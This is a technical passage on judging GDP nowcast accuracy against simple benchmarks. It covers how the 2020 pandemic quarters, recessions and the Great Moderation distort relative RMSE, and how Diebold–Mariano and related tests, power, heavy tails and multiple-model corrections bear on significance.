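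Suppose average growth is 3 percent and an AR(1) puts a weight of 0.3 on last quarter's departure from the average. After second-quarter growth of −31.4 percent, it forecasts third-quarter growth of 3 + 0.3 × (−31.4 − 3), or −7.3 percent.

| Quarter of 2020 | Growth one quarter earlier | AR(1) forecast | Actual growth | AR(1) error | Error of a constant 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −5.0 | 0.6 | −32.9 | −33.5 | −35.9 |
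| Third | −31.4 | −7.3 | 33.1 | 40.4 | 30.1 |
| Fourth | 33.1 | 12.0 | 4.6 | −7.4 | 1.6 |

The AR(1) did slightly better than the constant when GDP collapsed. It then wrongly forecast another fall in the third quarter and continued rapid growth in the fourth. BEA has since revised the second and third quarters to −28.0 and 34.9 percent, but the AR(1)'s third-quarter error would be about the same, at 41 points.

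To see what this does to a published ratio, suppose that over the 40 quarters up to the first quarter of 2020, the AR(1), the constant forecast and a nowcast all had an RMSE of 2 points. The nowcast then misses by 10 points in the second quarter, by 10 in the third and by 2 in the fourth. These are the RMSEs relative to the AR(1):

| Last quarter in the window | Constant forecast | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|
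| First quarter of 2020 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second quarter | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Third quarter | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Over the longest window, the nowcast has a relative RMSE of 0.35, even though it had no advantage in 40 quarters and then missed by 10 points twice. Every forecast that did not repeat the AR(1)'s mistake gains on it in the third quarter, including the constant forecast, which uses no recent data. But that mistake explains only a small part of the nowcast's low ratio. Against the constant forecast, the ratio would still be 0.39, because the fall and the rebound were so large that any forecast that captured most of them would have a low ratio.

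The end date may also explain why two studies disagree about the simplest benchmarks. In Karagiannakis's ranking, which runs to March 2021 and includes the rebound, a constant-growth forecast was 16 percent more accurate than an AR(1). In Siliverstovs's data, which stop just before the rebound, in the second quarter of 2020, the AR(2)'s RMSE was about 5 percent lower than the historical mean's. Adding the third quarter to the example likewise favors the constant, lowering its ratio from 1.06 to 0.90.

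Including the pandemic in the window can also make a nowcast's relative RMSE rise as the release approaches. In 2002–2019, the New York Fed's RMSE relative to the historical mean's fell, as expected, from 0.83 ten weeks before the release to 0.67 in the release week. With the first half of 2020 included, it rose from 0.43 to 0.56. Siliverstovs traced the rise to the second quarter of 2020. The nowcast for that quarter was very close to the eventual figure between 12 and 7 weeks before the release, but from the end of May it rose with the improving monthly data, away from the outcome. His published errors imply that the nowcast's RMSE for the two pandemic quarters was about 5 points at ten weeks and 13 points in the release week, compared with 25 for the historical mean.

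The pandemic also changes the verdict on other nowcasts. Németh and Hadházi's convolutional network, for example, only matched a factor model in 2012–19 but had about half the factor model's RMSE in the window that ran to mid-2024.

The simplest way to keep the pandemic quarters from distorting the comparison is to report a separate ratio for the years before 2020. A ratio that includes those quarters is a poor guide to how the nowcast will perform in an ordinary quarter. They still matter, though, since a nowcast that showed the collapse within weeks was useful at the time.

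### Recessions in other studies

The New York Fed's nowcast is not unusual. Chauvet and Potter's *Forecasting Output* (2013) compares forecasts of US output growth for quarters from 1992 to 2010, made with the data available at the time. The forecasts come from simple autoregressions, vector autoregressions, the Blue Chip consensus, a factor model that switches between expansion and recession states, and a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives the economy's behaviour from the choices of households and firms.

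All the methods Chauvet and Potter compared made larger errors in recessions than in expansions. In expansions, none of them was more accurate than an AR(2). In recessions, only the state-switching factor model and the Blue Chip consensus were clearly better than the AR(2), while the vector autoregressions were worse. These results don't support a general rule that sophisticated models beat simple ones in recessions. Chauvet and Potter recommended using separate models for normal times and for abrupt changes.

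Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, extended the split between recessions and expansions to nowcasts from monthly data. His window ran from 1985 to the third quarter of 2011, and 14 of its 107 quarters were in recessions. He evaluated a Bayesian regression on up to twelve monthly indicators, for which Carriero, Clark and Marcellino had reported RMSE gains of up to 22 percent over an AR(2). He reported that the gain was close to 60 percent in recessions, while the AR(2) was about as accurate in expansions.

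He also nowcast growth from one indicator at a time. A regression on housing starts, made just after the quarter ended, was about as accurate as the AR(2) overall, with a relative RMSE of 1.008, but the ratio was 1.180 in expansions and 0.708 in recessions. The regression predicted the 2008 slump well, then badly underestimated growth in the recovery. A regression on new orders beat the AR(2) in both phases, with ratios of 0.942 in expansions and 0.635 in recessions.

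Averages of the single-indicator regressions severely underestimated the depth of the 2008–09 recession, while the regression on all the indicators together captured it once enough monthly data had arrived. A test on expansions alone would probably have missed this advantage of using more series.

Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability*, applied the same split to 216 quarterly US series. For each one they compared an AR(4) with an AR(4) plus five factors, which they extracted from about a hundred of the series. The test covered 1985 to mid-2018 and imitated real time with revised data. It concerns forecasts for the next quarter or later, and so starts one step beyond a nowcast. These are some of the relative RMSEs:

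| Target | Whole window | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, one quarter ahead | 1.018 | 1.166 | 0.768 |
| GDP, four quarters ahead | 0.911 | 1.230 | 0.756 |
| Business hours worked, one quarter ahead | 0.899 | 1.030 | 0.560 |
| Private investment, one quarter ahead | 0.795 | 0.935 | 0.488 |
| Consumer prices, one quarter ahead | 1.109 | 1.000 | 1.338 |

Recessions made up only about a tenth of the window. For GDP four quarters ahead, the factor model was 9 percent more accurate over the whole window, yet 23 percent less accurate during expansions. (At longer horizons, Siliverstovs and Wochner extended each recession by a few quarters, because annual growth stays low after a recession ends.)

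One quarter ahead, the factors improved on the AR(4) for 62 percent of the 216 series in recessions and for 39 percent in expansions. Four quarters ahead, the shares were 69 and 25 percent. For at least two-thirds of the series, the relative RMSE over the whole window overstated the factor model's performance in expansions and understated it in recessions.

Not every target follows the pattern. The factor model improved forecasts of investment in both phases. For consumer prices, it matched the AR(4) in expansions and did much worse in recessions, and it did poorly for many other prices, housing and exchange rates. The recession gains are therefore mainly in output, employment and similar series, which move together in a downturn, so a few common factors can summarise them.

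There is also some evidence of gains in normal times. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, forecasts GDP growth from components such as consumer spending. The forecasts were more accurate than an AR(2) up to three quarters ahead, with the largest gains in recessions and modest ones in expansions. These forecasts use one or two carefully chosen series instead of a large data set.

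### The calmer economy after 1985

The same problem arises over decades. From the mid-1980s, US growth and inflation became much less volatile, a change economists call the Great Moderation. In *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006) studied what happened to forecasts. They tested statistical models on 131 monthly series, estimating each model on the latest ten years of data, and also examined forecasts from the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their benchmark for output was average growth over the previous ten years.

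For growth in the current quarter, their figures imply the following:

| Forecasts of current-quarter output growth | 1975–84 | 1985–99 | 1975–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the ten-year average (points) | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| RMSE of the Greenbook (points) | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Relative RMSE of the Greenbook | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Relative RMSE of the professional survey | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

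The error of the Fed staff's Greenbook forecasts almost halved after 1985, but their relative RMSE rose because the simple benchmark's error fell by more than 60 percent. Zarnowitz had found the opposite for earlier years, when the economy became harder to predict and professional forecasters' ratios fell.

The ratio for the whole period, 0.66, is close to the one for 1975–84. Those ten years were only 40 percent of the window but had 82 percent of the weight in the relative MSE, calculated with the same formula as the weight of the financial crisis. A forecaster who chose a method in 2000 based on its record since 1975 would mostly have been choosing the one that worked best in the 1970s and early 1980s.

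The relative performance of the statistical methods changed more sharply. For industrial production a year ahead, an autoregression with added factors had a relative RMSE of 0.66 in 1971–84 and 1.10 in 1985–2002. The main exception was employment, for which the factor model's one-month-ahead ratio was 0.71 in the first period and 0.67 in the second.

Some predictors also became less informative, so the falling benchmark error is only part of the explanation. Before 1985, seven of the ten best single predictors of real activity a year ahead were interest rate spreads, which measure the gap between long-term rates and the Fed's short-term rate. When D'Agostino and colleagues removed the eight spreads from the data set, the factor model's ratio for industrial production a year ahead rose from 0.66 to 0.81. After 1985, most of the spreads were no longer among the best predictors. The autoregressions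 changed much less than the models with many series, which also suggests that the links between series had weakened.

The period from 1975 to 1984 also includes the deep recession of 1981–82, whereas 1985 to 1999 includes only the short one of 1990–91. Some of the fall in predictability may therefore arise because predictability differs between expansions and recessions. The results stop before the 2008 crisis, which would have been the best test of this explanation. In Siliverstovs's data, the New York Fed's model regained a large advantage during that crisis, so the loss of predictability was not permanent, at least for nowcasts.

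D'Agostino and colleagues found that professional forecasters kept some of their advantage for the current quarter during the Great Moderation, and attributed this to the monthly data available within the quarter. The case for nowcasting therefore weakened less in that period than the case for forecasting a year ahead.

### How much recessions should count

Siliverstovs objects to a single relative RMSE because it makes a sophisticated model look better than it is in expansions, which make up most quarters. The main reply is that policymakers most need accurate figures when GDP is about to fall. A central bank that relies on average growth loses little in a normal quarter, but it would have missed the 2008 recession.

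Ten weeks before the release, the New York Fed's nowcast had an RMSE of 1.7 points in expansions, against 1.5 for the historical mean. In the financial crisis, the nowcast's RMSE was 2.8 points, against 5.4 for the mean. Using the nowcast instead of the mean thus raised the RMSE by 0.2 points in expansions and lowered it by 2.6 points in the crisis.

Whether the nowcast is worth using depends on how often recessions occur. Its MSE was 0.62 higher than the benchmark's in an average expansion quarter and 20.9 lower in an average crisis quarter. If all recessions were as severe as the crisis, the nowcast would break even with recessions in 0.62 / (0.62 + 20.9), or about 3 percent, of quarters. Recessions made up 13 percent of quarters in 1985–2011. Most are milder than that of 2008, but even if the typical gain were only a quarter as large, the nowcast would break even at 11 percent. Twenty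 weeks before the release, however, it would break even only if recessions as bad as the financial crisis made up 19 percent of quarters. On this evidence, a user who cares about squared errors should prefer the historical mean before the quarter begins and the nowcast from the middle of the quarter onwards.

The calculation is based on one crisis, and all seven of its quarters come from the New York Fed's later reconstruction. The live record up to mid-2020 covers 16 quarters of expansion and the two pandemic quarters.

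Reporting a ratio for recessions alone would not settle the matter either, because it favours pessimistic forecasts. For example, a forecast of zero growth in every quarter contains no information, yet on FRED's figures its RMSE relative to a constant forecast of 3 percent is 0.67 over the seven quarters of the financial crisis. Over 2010–19, the ratio is 1.78. A ratio for expansions alone favours forecasters who never predict a recession. The author should therefore publish both ratios side by side, with the number of quarters in each.

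Authors cannot adjust NBER's dates to suit a model. Choosing the window after seeing the errors can make ordinary significance tests unreliable, though there are special tests for that situation. But NBER announces turning points many months after they happen, sometimes more than a year, so a forecaster cannot use its dates to switch from the historical mean to the nowcast when a recession begins. The same delay makes it hard to follow the advice to keep separate models for expansions and recessions.

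One response is to build the uncertainty into the forecast. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, add an estimated probability of recession to an autoregression:

forecast = constant + ρ × latest growth + δ × probability of recession

The probability of a recession is estimated from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. If δ, the coefficient on that probability, is −4 and the probability rises from 10 to 60 percent, the forecast falls by 2 points without the forecaster having to declare that a recession has begun.

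In a real-time test on US growth from 1981 to 2016, this model was more accurate overall than a plain autoregression, and its advantage was greatest in recessions and about a year ahead. It was also more accurate than models that switch between two states at every horizon over the whole window. In recessions, however, Kotchoni and Stevanovic report an advantage over those models only three and four quarters ahead, so the result is weakest at the horizons nearest to a nowcast. Their window also ends before the pandemic, when GDP collapsed for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

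## How much of the ratio is chance

Nearly all of the New York Fed nowcast's advantage in 2002–19 came from seven quarters. Other quarters would have produced a different ratio, so a value below 1 may be partly due to chance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) proposed the test that most economists now use to judge how much of the advantage is chance. Before then, forecasting studies usually just listed their error ratios, according to *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy* (Kunst, 2003). By the late 1990s, almost every forecasting study in a major journal used the test or a refinement of it.

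### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test begins with the difference between the two squared errors in each quarter:

d = b² − e²

b is the benchmark's error and e is the nowcast's, so d is positive when the nowcast was closer to the actual value. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, d averages zero. To test this, the forecaster divides the average d in the sample by its standard error. In a large sample, a result beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

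For the eight invented quarters used earlier, d is −0.75, −0.75, −1, −1, 11.25, 1.25, 0 and 0. The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 4.16, so the standard error is 4.16/√8, or 1.47, and the t-statistic is 0.76. The relative RMSE of 0.80 could therefore easily be due to chance.

That standard error assumes that d in one quarter is unrelated to d in the next. In macroeconomic studies the differences are typically positively correlated over time, as *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes, so each quarter adds less new evidence. The usual remedy replaces the variance of d with its long-run variance:

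long-run variance = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance of d, γⱼ is the covariance between values j quarters apart, and the weights w fall to zero as j grows. The standard error is the square root of the long-run variance divided by n. If the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring quarters, 0.09 two quarters apart and so on, the long-run variance is 1.86 times the ordinary variance, and the t-statistic falls by 27 percent.

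In 1997 Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold added a correction for small samples. They multiplied the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where h is the number of quarters ahead, and took the critical value from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 40 quarters and h = 1, the correction is tiny: the statistic shrinks by 1 percent and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.02. With eight quarters the critical value is 2.36. For h = 1, the multiplier is equivalent to dividing by n − 1 when calculating the variance, as the example above already does.

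### How many quarters a verdict needs

Suppose the benchmark's MSE is 4, the relative RMSE is 0.85 and the window has 40 quarters. The nowcast's MSE is 0.7225 × 4 = 2.89, so d, the benchmark's squared error minus the nowcast's, averages 1.11. If d has a standard deviation of 5, its mean has a standard error of 5/√40 = 0.79 and the t-statistic is 1.4, so the 15 percent cut in RMSE over ten years is not significant at the 5 percent level. With the same mean and standard deviation, the t-statistic would reach 1.96 with a window of (1.96 × 5/1.11)², or about 78 quarters.

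Even with 78 quarters, the t-statistic will fall short of 1.96 about half the time if the true gain is 1.11, because the sample average varies around the true gain. The forecaster needs about 160 quarters, or 40 years, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. If the differences have the autocorrelation described above, both sample sizes must be 1.86 times as large.

The standard deviation of d depends on how closely the two forecasts' errors move together. For normally distributed errors and the same two MSEs, the figures are:

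| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of d | t-statistic with 40 quarters | Quarters needed for 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 152 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 116 |
| 0.72 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 35 |

When the same surprises cause errors in both forecasts, those errors largely cancel in d, which makes the comparison less noisy. A ratio of 0.85 can therefore be strong evidence in one study and weak evidence in another with the same number of quarters.

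Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and recorded how large a ratio of error variances arose by chance 5 percent of the time. Converted to relative RMSE, his thresholds are:

| Errors | 20 quarters | 40 quarters | 80 quarters | 160 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
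| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of 0.5, each series also correlated 0.5 with its own past | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

In a one-sided test, a ratio is significant only if it is below the threshold. Ashley concluded that a 20 percent cut in MSE, a relative RMSE of 0.89, typically needs more than 100 observations to be significant. Hopp's test on 2005–10 had 24 quarters. The LSTM's ratio of 0.641 is below all four thresholds for 20 quarters, and the factor model's 0.862 is above all four. This comparison is rough because errors in the financial crisis were far from normal.

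Even professional forecasters' gains over a benchmark can be hard to distinguish from chance. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), a paper on a software package for these tests, reproduces an earlier comparison of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with an autoregression over 1985–2007. For growth in the current quarter, the survey's relative RMSE was 0.806 against BEA's first release, with a p-value of 0.02 (the probability of so large a difference if the two were equally accurate). Against the figures available one quarter later, the ratio was 0.878 and the p-value 0.07, even with 91 quarters of data. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the ratio was 0.925 and the p-value 0.44.

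### Extreme quarters

A single dramatic quarter can produce a very low ratio but not a significant one. Suppose d is enormous in one quarter and zero in all the others. The outlier raises the average and the standard error by the same proportion, so the t-statistic is exactly 1 whatever the outlier's size. With k equally large gains in n quarters and zeros elsewhere, it is

t = √[k(n − 1) / (n − k)]

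In a window of 40 quarters, two such gains give 1.4, three give 1.8 and four give 2.1.

In the invented pandemic example from the previous section, the nowcast had no advantage over the AR(1) for 40 quarters and then missed by far less in 2020, which gave it a relative RMSE of 0.35. That ratio is much lower than the 0.85 in the power example, but both have a t-statistic of about 1.4.

Ashley describes a case where one extreme quarter made a model's advantage look more statistically significant. Two models of the US wheat market, which differed only in the wheat price they used, forecast consumption for 16 quarters. One model's MSE was 19 percent lower, and a test that resampled the errors put the significance level between 0.3 and 3 percent. Without the extreme quarter, the advantage was still 15 percent, but the significance level rose to between 3 and 14 percent. Ashley advised plotting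 the errors before running any test.

*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) shows that when extreme errors are so common that d has infinite variance, the t-statistic does not follow a normal distribution, even in very long samples. A test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time may then reject it up to 70 percent of the time. Squaring the errors makes the problem worse, because the squares can have infinite variance even when the errors do not.

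Rare recessions are one way this could happen in nowcasting. A nowcast might lose slightly to the historical mean in every expansion and make up the loss in a slump every 15 years. About a third of ten-year windows would miss the slump and contain only small, steady losses, and in those windows the nowcast would test as significantly worse.

Frederiksen and colleagues suggest recalculating the statistic on many short stretches of the data and taking the critical values from the results. When they applied this to forecasts of exchange-rate risk, they could no longer reject simple rolling-window forecasts as inferior, though a more elaborate model had come out ahead of all nine competitors under the standard test. The method would be hard to use on most nowcasts because forty quarters of GDP contain few separate stretches. It is also unclear whether GDP errors have tails as heavy as those of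 emerging-market currencies.

### Critical values for short samples

An estimate of the long-run variance from a few dozen quarters is imprecise, and the normal critical value of 1.96 doesn't account for this. "Fixed-smoothing" methods use more of the covariances between quarters and raise the critical value to allow for the extra noise. A cruder alternative is to split the window into a few blocks, average d within each, and run an ordinary t-test on the averages.

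Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' nowcasts with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. Their statistics, with the critical values that their formulas imply, include:

| Version of the test | t-statistic | 5 percent critical value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the 1997 small-sample correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
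| Few covariances, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| More covariances, fixed-smoothing critical value | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Five blocks of eight quarters | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

Two other fixed-smoothing versions also failed to reject equal accuracy. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the tests disagree.

Their simulations support that advice more strongly for long horizons than for nowcasts. With 75 observations and forecasts 12 periods ahead, the original test wrongly rejected equal accuracy about 16 percent of the time, against about 5 percent for the fixed-smoothing tests. One period ahead, the original test's rate was also close to 5 percent. For nowcasters, the tests' low power is more worrying. When one forecast truly was better, no version detected the difference more than 13 percent of the time with 75 observations, after adjustment for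 false rejections. An insignificant result from so short a window is therefore little evidence that the two forecasts are equally accurate.

### Better in principle or better in practice

Two economists can apply these tests to the same nowcast, reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because they are testing different hypotheses. West's hypothesis is about models with their true coefficients, while *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) tests a hypothesis about forecasts that include estimation error.

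The two hypotheses lead to different choices in the earlier example, where 20 predictors explain 10 percent of the remaining variance. The relative RMSE would be √0.9, or 0.95, with known coefficients, but it is 1.04 with coefficients estimated on 120 quarters. Someone testing West's hypothesis should conclude that the larger model is better, and someone testing Giacomini and White's should prefer the ARMA benchmark. With 400 quarters, both would prefer the larger model.

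Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, describe the practical hypothesis as a stricter standard. The extra coefficients must be non-zero, and the forecaster must also estimate them accurately enough that including them reduces forecast error.

West's framework allows for estimation error by adding terms to the long-run variance. These terms vanish when the evaluation window is short relative to the estimation sample, or when a forecaster estimates two non-nested models by least squares and compares them by MSE. In either case, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic works without adjustment.

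The test fails when the benchmark is nested in the nowcasting model, as an AR(1) is in a regression that adds monthly series to it. If the extra series are useless, the two models are identical at their true coefficients, so their errors are the same every quarter and d is always zero. The statistic is then zero divided by zero, and the value the forecaster calculates comes entirely from estimation noise.

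Estimation noise raises the larger model's MSE, so the Clark–West adjustment removes it before testing. With 20 useless predictors estimated on 120 quarters and a benchmark MSE of 1, d (the benchmark's squared error minus the larger model's) averages −0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.94. Over a 40-quarter window, the unadjusted t-statistic is centred on about −1.4 instead of 0.

Giacomini and White's approach avoids the zero variance if the forecaster always estimates on a window of fixed length, such as the 15 years that Babii and colleagues used. The estimates then never converge to their true values, so d keeps varying however long the test lasts. A forecaster who keeps adding data to the estimation sample cannot rely on this.

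For nested models, Clark and McCracken (2009) proposed another way to test the practical hypothesis. They assumed that the extra coefficients are small but not zero, so that the information they add exactly offsets the error from estimating them. They used resampled data to find critical values. The 20 predictors above would meet this condition if they explained 17 percent of the remaining variance.

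Many nowcasting models overlap with the benchmark without clearly nesting it. A factor model without past GDP does not contain the AR(1), but both reduce to a constant forecast if neither the factors nor past growth matter. The standard statistic also breaks down in that case. To prevent this, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the statistic's numerator and denominator, so the forecaster does not have to determine first whether the models overlap.

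Models with hundreds of predictors raise a further problem. Clark and McCracken point out that most of this theory assumes the number of coefficients stays fixed as the data grow, and that the distribution of the statistics can become much more complicated when it does not.

### Comparing forecasts or comparing models

Diebold objected to much of this work. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) wrote that the Diebold-Mariano test is meant for comparing existing forecasts, such as a survey's, and "was not intended for comparing models". He argued that economists who want to know whether a model's extra predictors matter have simpler and more convincing tests that use the full sample.

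Holding data back for testing can make a useful series much harder to detect. Suppose one monthly series explains 5 percent of the variance of growth and the forecaster has 160 quarters of data. An ordinary regression on all 160 quarters gives the series an average t-statistic of about 2.9. If the forecaster estimates on 120 quarters and tests on the other 40, the Diebold–Mariano statistic averages only about 0.6, and the Clark–West version about 1.3.

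In 2005, Inoue and Kilian argued that predictors can be significant within the sample but fail outside it mainly because in-sample tests have greater power. Economists had often noticed this pattern and blamed data mining, the search through many models for one that happens to fit.

In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) accepted that out-of-sample tests are weak but defended them as protection against data mining. They simulated a target unrelated to any predictor. Searching 25 predictors for the best model with one to four of them produced an apparently significant in-sample result more than 70 percent of the time. For models with four predictors, the chance of a false success out of sample reached 5 percent only when the search covered all 4,845 combinations of 20 predictors. They added that this protection depends on using ordinary critical values, and that adjustments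 such as Clark and West's, which compensate large models for their estimation noise, remove much of it.

Diebold's advice is sound for an economist who wants to know whether Google searches are related to GDP growth, but it suits a high-dimensional nowcast less well. The usual full-sample tests are not available when there are more coefficients than quarters, and someone deciding whether to publish a nowcast needs to know how large its errors are when it uses estimated coefficients and only the data available at the time.

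Kunst went further and argued that forecasters should not use significance tests to choose a model. They need some model for next quarter's nowcast, and a result of "no significant difference" gives them no basis for choosing one. Testing also favours the benchmark by default, even though a more elaborate model takes little effort to run and two different models are almost never exactly equally accurate. In his simulations, each with ten forecasts from moderately persistent data, the test usually could not distinguish an autoregression from a moving-average model.

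A ratio of 0.85 with a t-statistic of 1.4 is a reason to pick the nowcast if the task is only to choose between it and the benchmark. The same result does not establish that monthly data add information to past GDP, which is a claim about the economy.

### Choosing the window after seeing the results

The critical values so far are valid only if the author fixed the evaluation window in advance. If an author tests a nowcast over 40 quarters and again over the last 20, then reports whichever result looks better, a nowcast no better than the benchmark has about an 8 percent chance of appearing significant in a one-sided 5 percent test. Hansen and Timmermann report that, for simple regressions, searching over every possible starting date can more than quadruple the 5 percent false positive rate.

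In 2012 Rossi and Inoue proposed tests that allow for a search over estimation windows. The forecaster calculates the statistic for a range of windows, takes the largest value or the average, and compares it with critical values derived for that procedure, so the result does not depend on one chosen window.

A nowcast's advantage may also change over time, which the ordinary test handles badly. Suppose d averages 0 in the first 20 quarters and 2.2 in the next 20, with a standard deviation of 5 around each average. The overall average of 1.1 gives a t-statistic of 1.4 if the standard error ignores autocorrelation. A long-run variance with nine covariance terms, including γ₀, counts the shift as persistent noise and lowers the statistic to 1.2. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) fix this by measuring variation around a local average instead of the whole-window average.

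Giacomini and Rossi's 2010 fluctuation test checks for shifts in relative accuracy. It averages d over a moving window and divides each average by its standard error. Because the forecaster looks at many windows, the critical value rises to about 3 if each window covers 30 percent of the sample. Their one-time reversal test checks instead for a single date after which one forecast became more accurate.

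In the power example, a 12-quarter window would need an average d of 3 × 5/√12, or 4.3, to cross that threshold. The benchmark's MSE is 4, so even a nowcast with no errors would fall short unless the benchmark did unusually badly in those quarters. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) proposes a test for periods as short as 6 to 12 observations that also covers several forecast horizons at once. The test was designed for monthly inflation, which has 12 observations a year, compared with four for quarterly data.

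### The best of eighty

Authors who compare dozens of models naturally highlight the one with the lowest ratio, and part of its lead is luck. Suppose every model is truly as accurate as the benchmark, all errors are normally distributed, and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.78. With a benchmark MSE of 4, d then has a standard deviation of 5, as before.

Over 40 quarters, a forecast's measured MSE has a standard error of √(2/40), or 22 percent. Much of this variation is shared, because all the forecasts face the same shocks. The part specific to each forecast has a standard error of about 14 percent. The luckiest of 80 models will typically be about 2.4 of these smaller standard errors below the average, which puts its MSE about 30 percent below the benchmark's after allowing for the skewed distribution of squared errors.

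| Models compared | Typical lowest relative RMSE, 40 quarters | Typical lowest relative RMSE, 80 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

A forecaster could therefore report a 17 percent improvement over ten years from a set of models with no real advantage. Chance produces smaller apparent improvements when the models only add random numbers to the benchmark. If 80 forecasters each add five random series to an ARMA model, estimate the coefficients on 120 quarters and test on 40, the lowest of the 80 ratios is typically about 0.94, even though the average is 1.02.

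Karagiannakis's ranking has 80 specifications that use outside data and covers 73 quarters. Its lowest ratio to the constant-growth forecast in the earlier table was 0.843, while the calculation above gives about 0.88 for luck alone. The real gap could be wider, because his models share many predictors and probably make more similar errors than the calculation assumes. It could also be narrower, because the pandemic quarters make large chance differences more likely. His monthly ranking contains three nowcasts of each quarter, which are far from independent, and he uses a separate quarter-end comparison for statistical tests.

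A simple correction divides the 5 percent level by the number of models. With 80 models, the one-sided critical value rises from 1.64 to 3.23, and the gain of 1.11 in the power example would need about 211 quarters to become significant, up from 55 for a single model. The correction is too strict when the models are similar, because they then give fewer than 80 independent chances of a lucky result.

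Halbert White's 2000 "reality check" accounts for the resemblance between models. The forecaster finds the model with the largest average d, then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing blocks of quarters at random from the real one, using the same quarters for every model. The forecaster shifts each model's differences so that its true advantage is zero, then records the largest average in each artificial history. If more than 5 percent of these exceed the real one, luck could explain the best model's advantage. Including many very poor models makes White's test less likely to detect a good one, and Peter Hansen's 2005 version reduces their influence. Frederiksen and colleagues show that heavy tails distort these tests as well.

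Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set (2011) does not require a benchmark. It starts with every model and tests whether all are equally accurate. If not, it drops the worst and repeats the test until it can no longer reject equality. With a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, the remaining models include the best one. The set may be large when the evaluation window is short. If it still contains the ARMA or constant-growth forecast, the data have not ruled out that this simple forecast is as accurate as any of the others.

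These corrections cover only the models in the calculation. An author who tried 300 specifications and published 80 would have to include the other 220 too, and readers usually can't tell how many an author tried.
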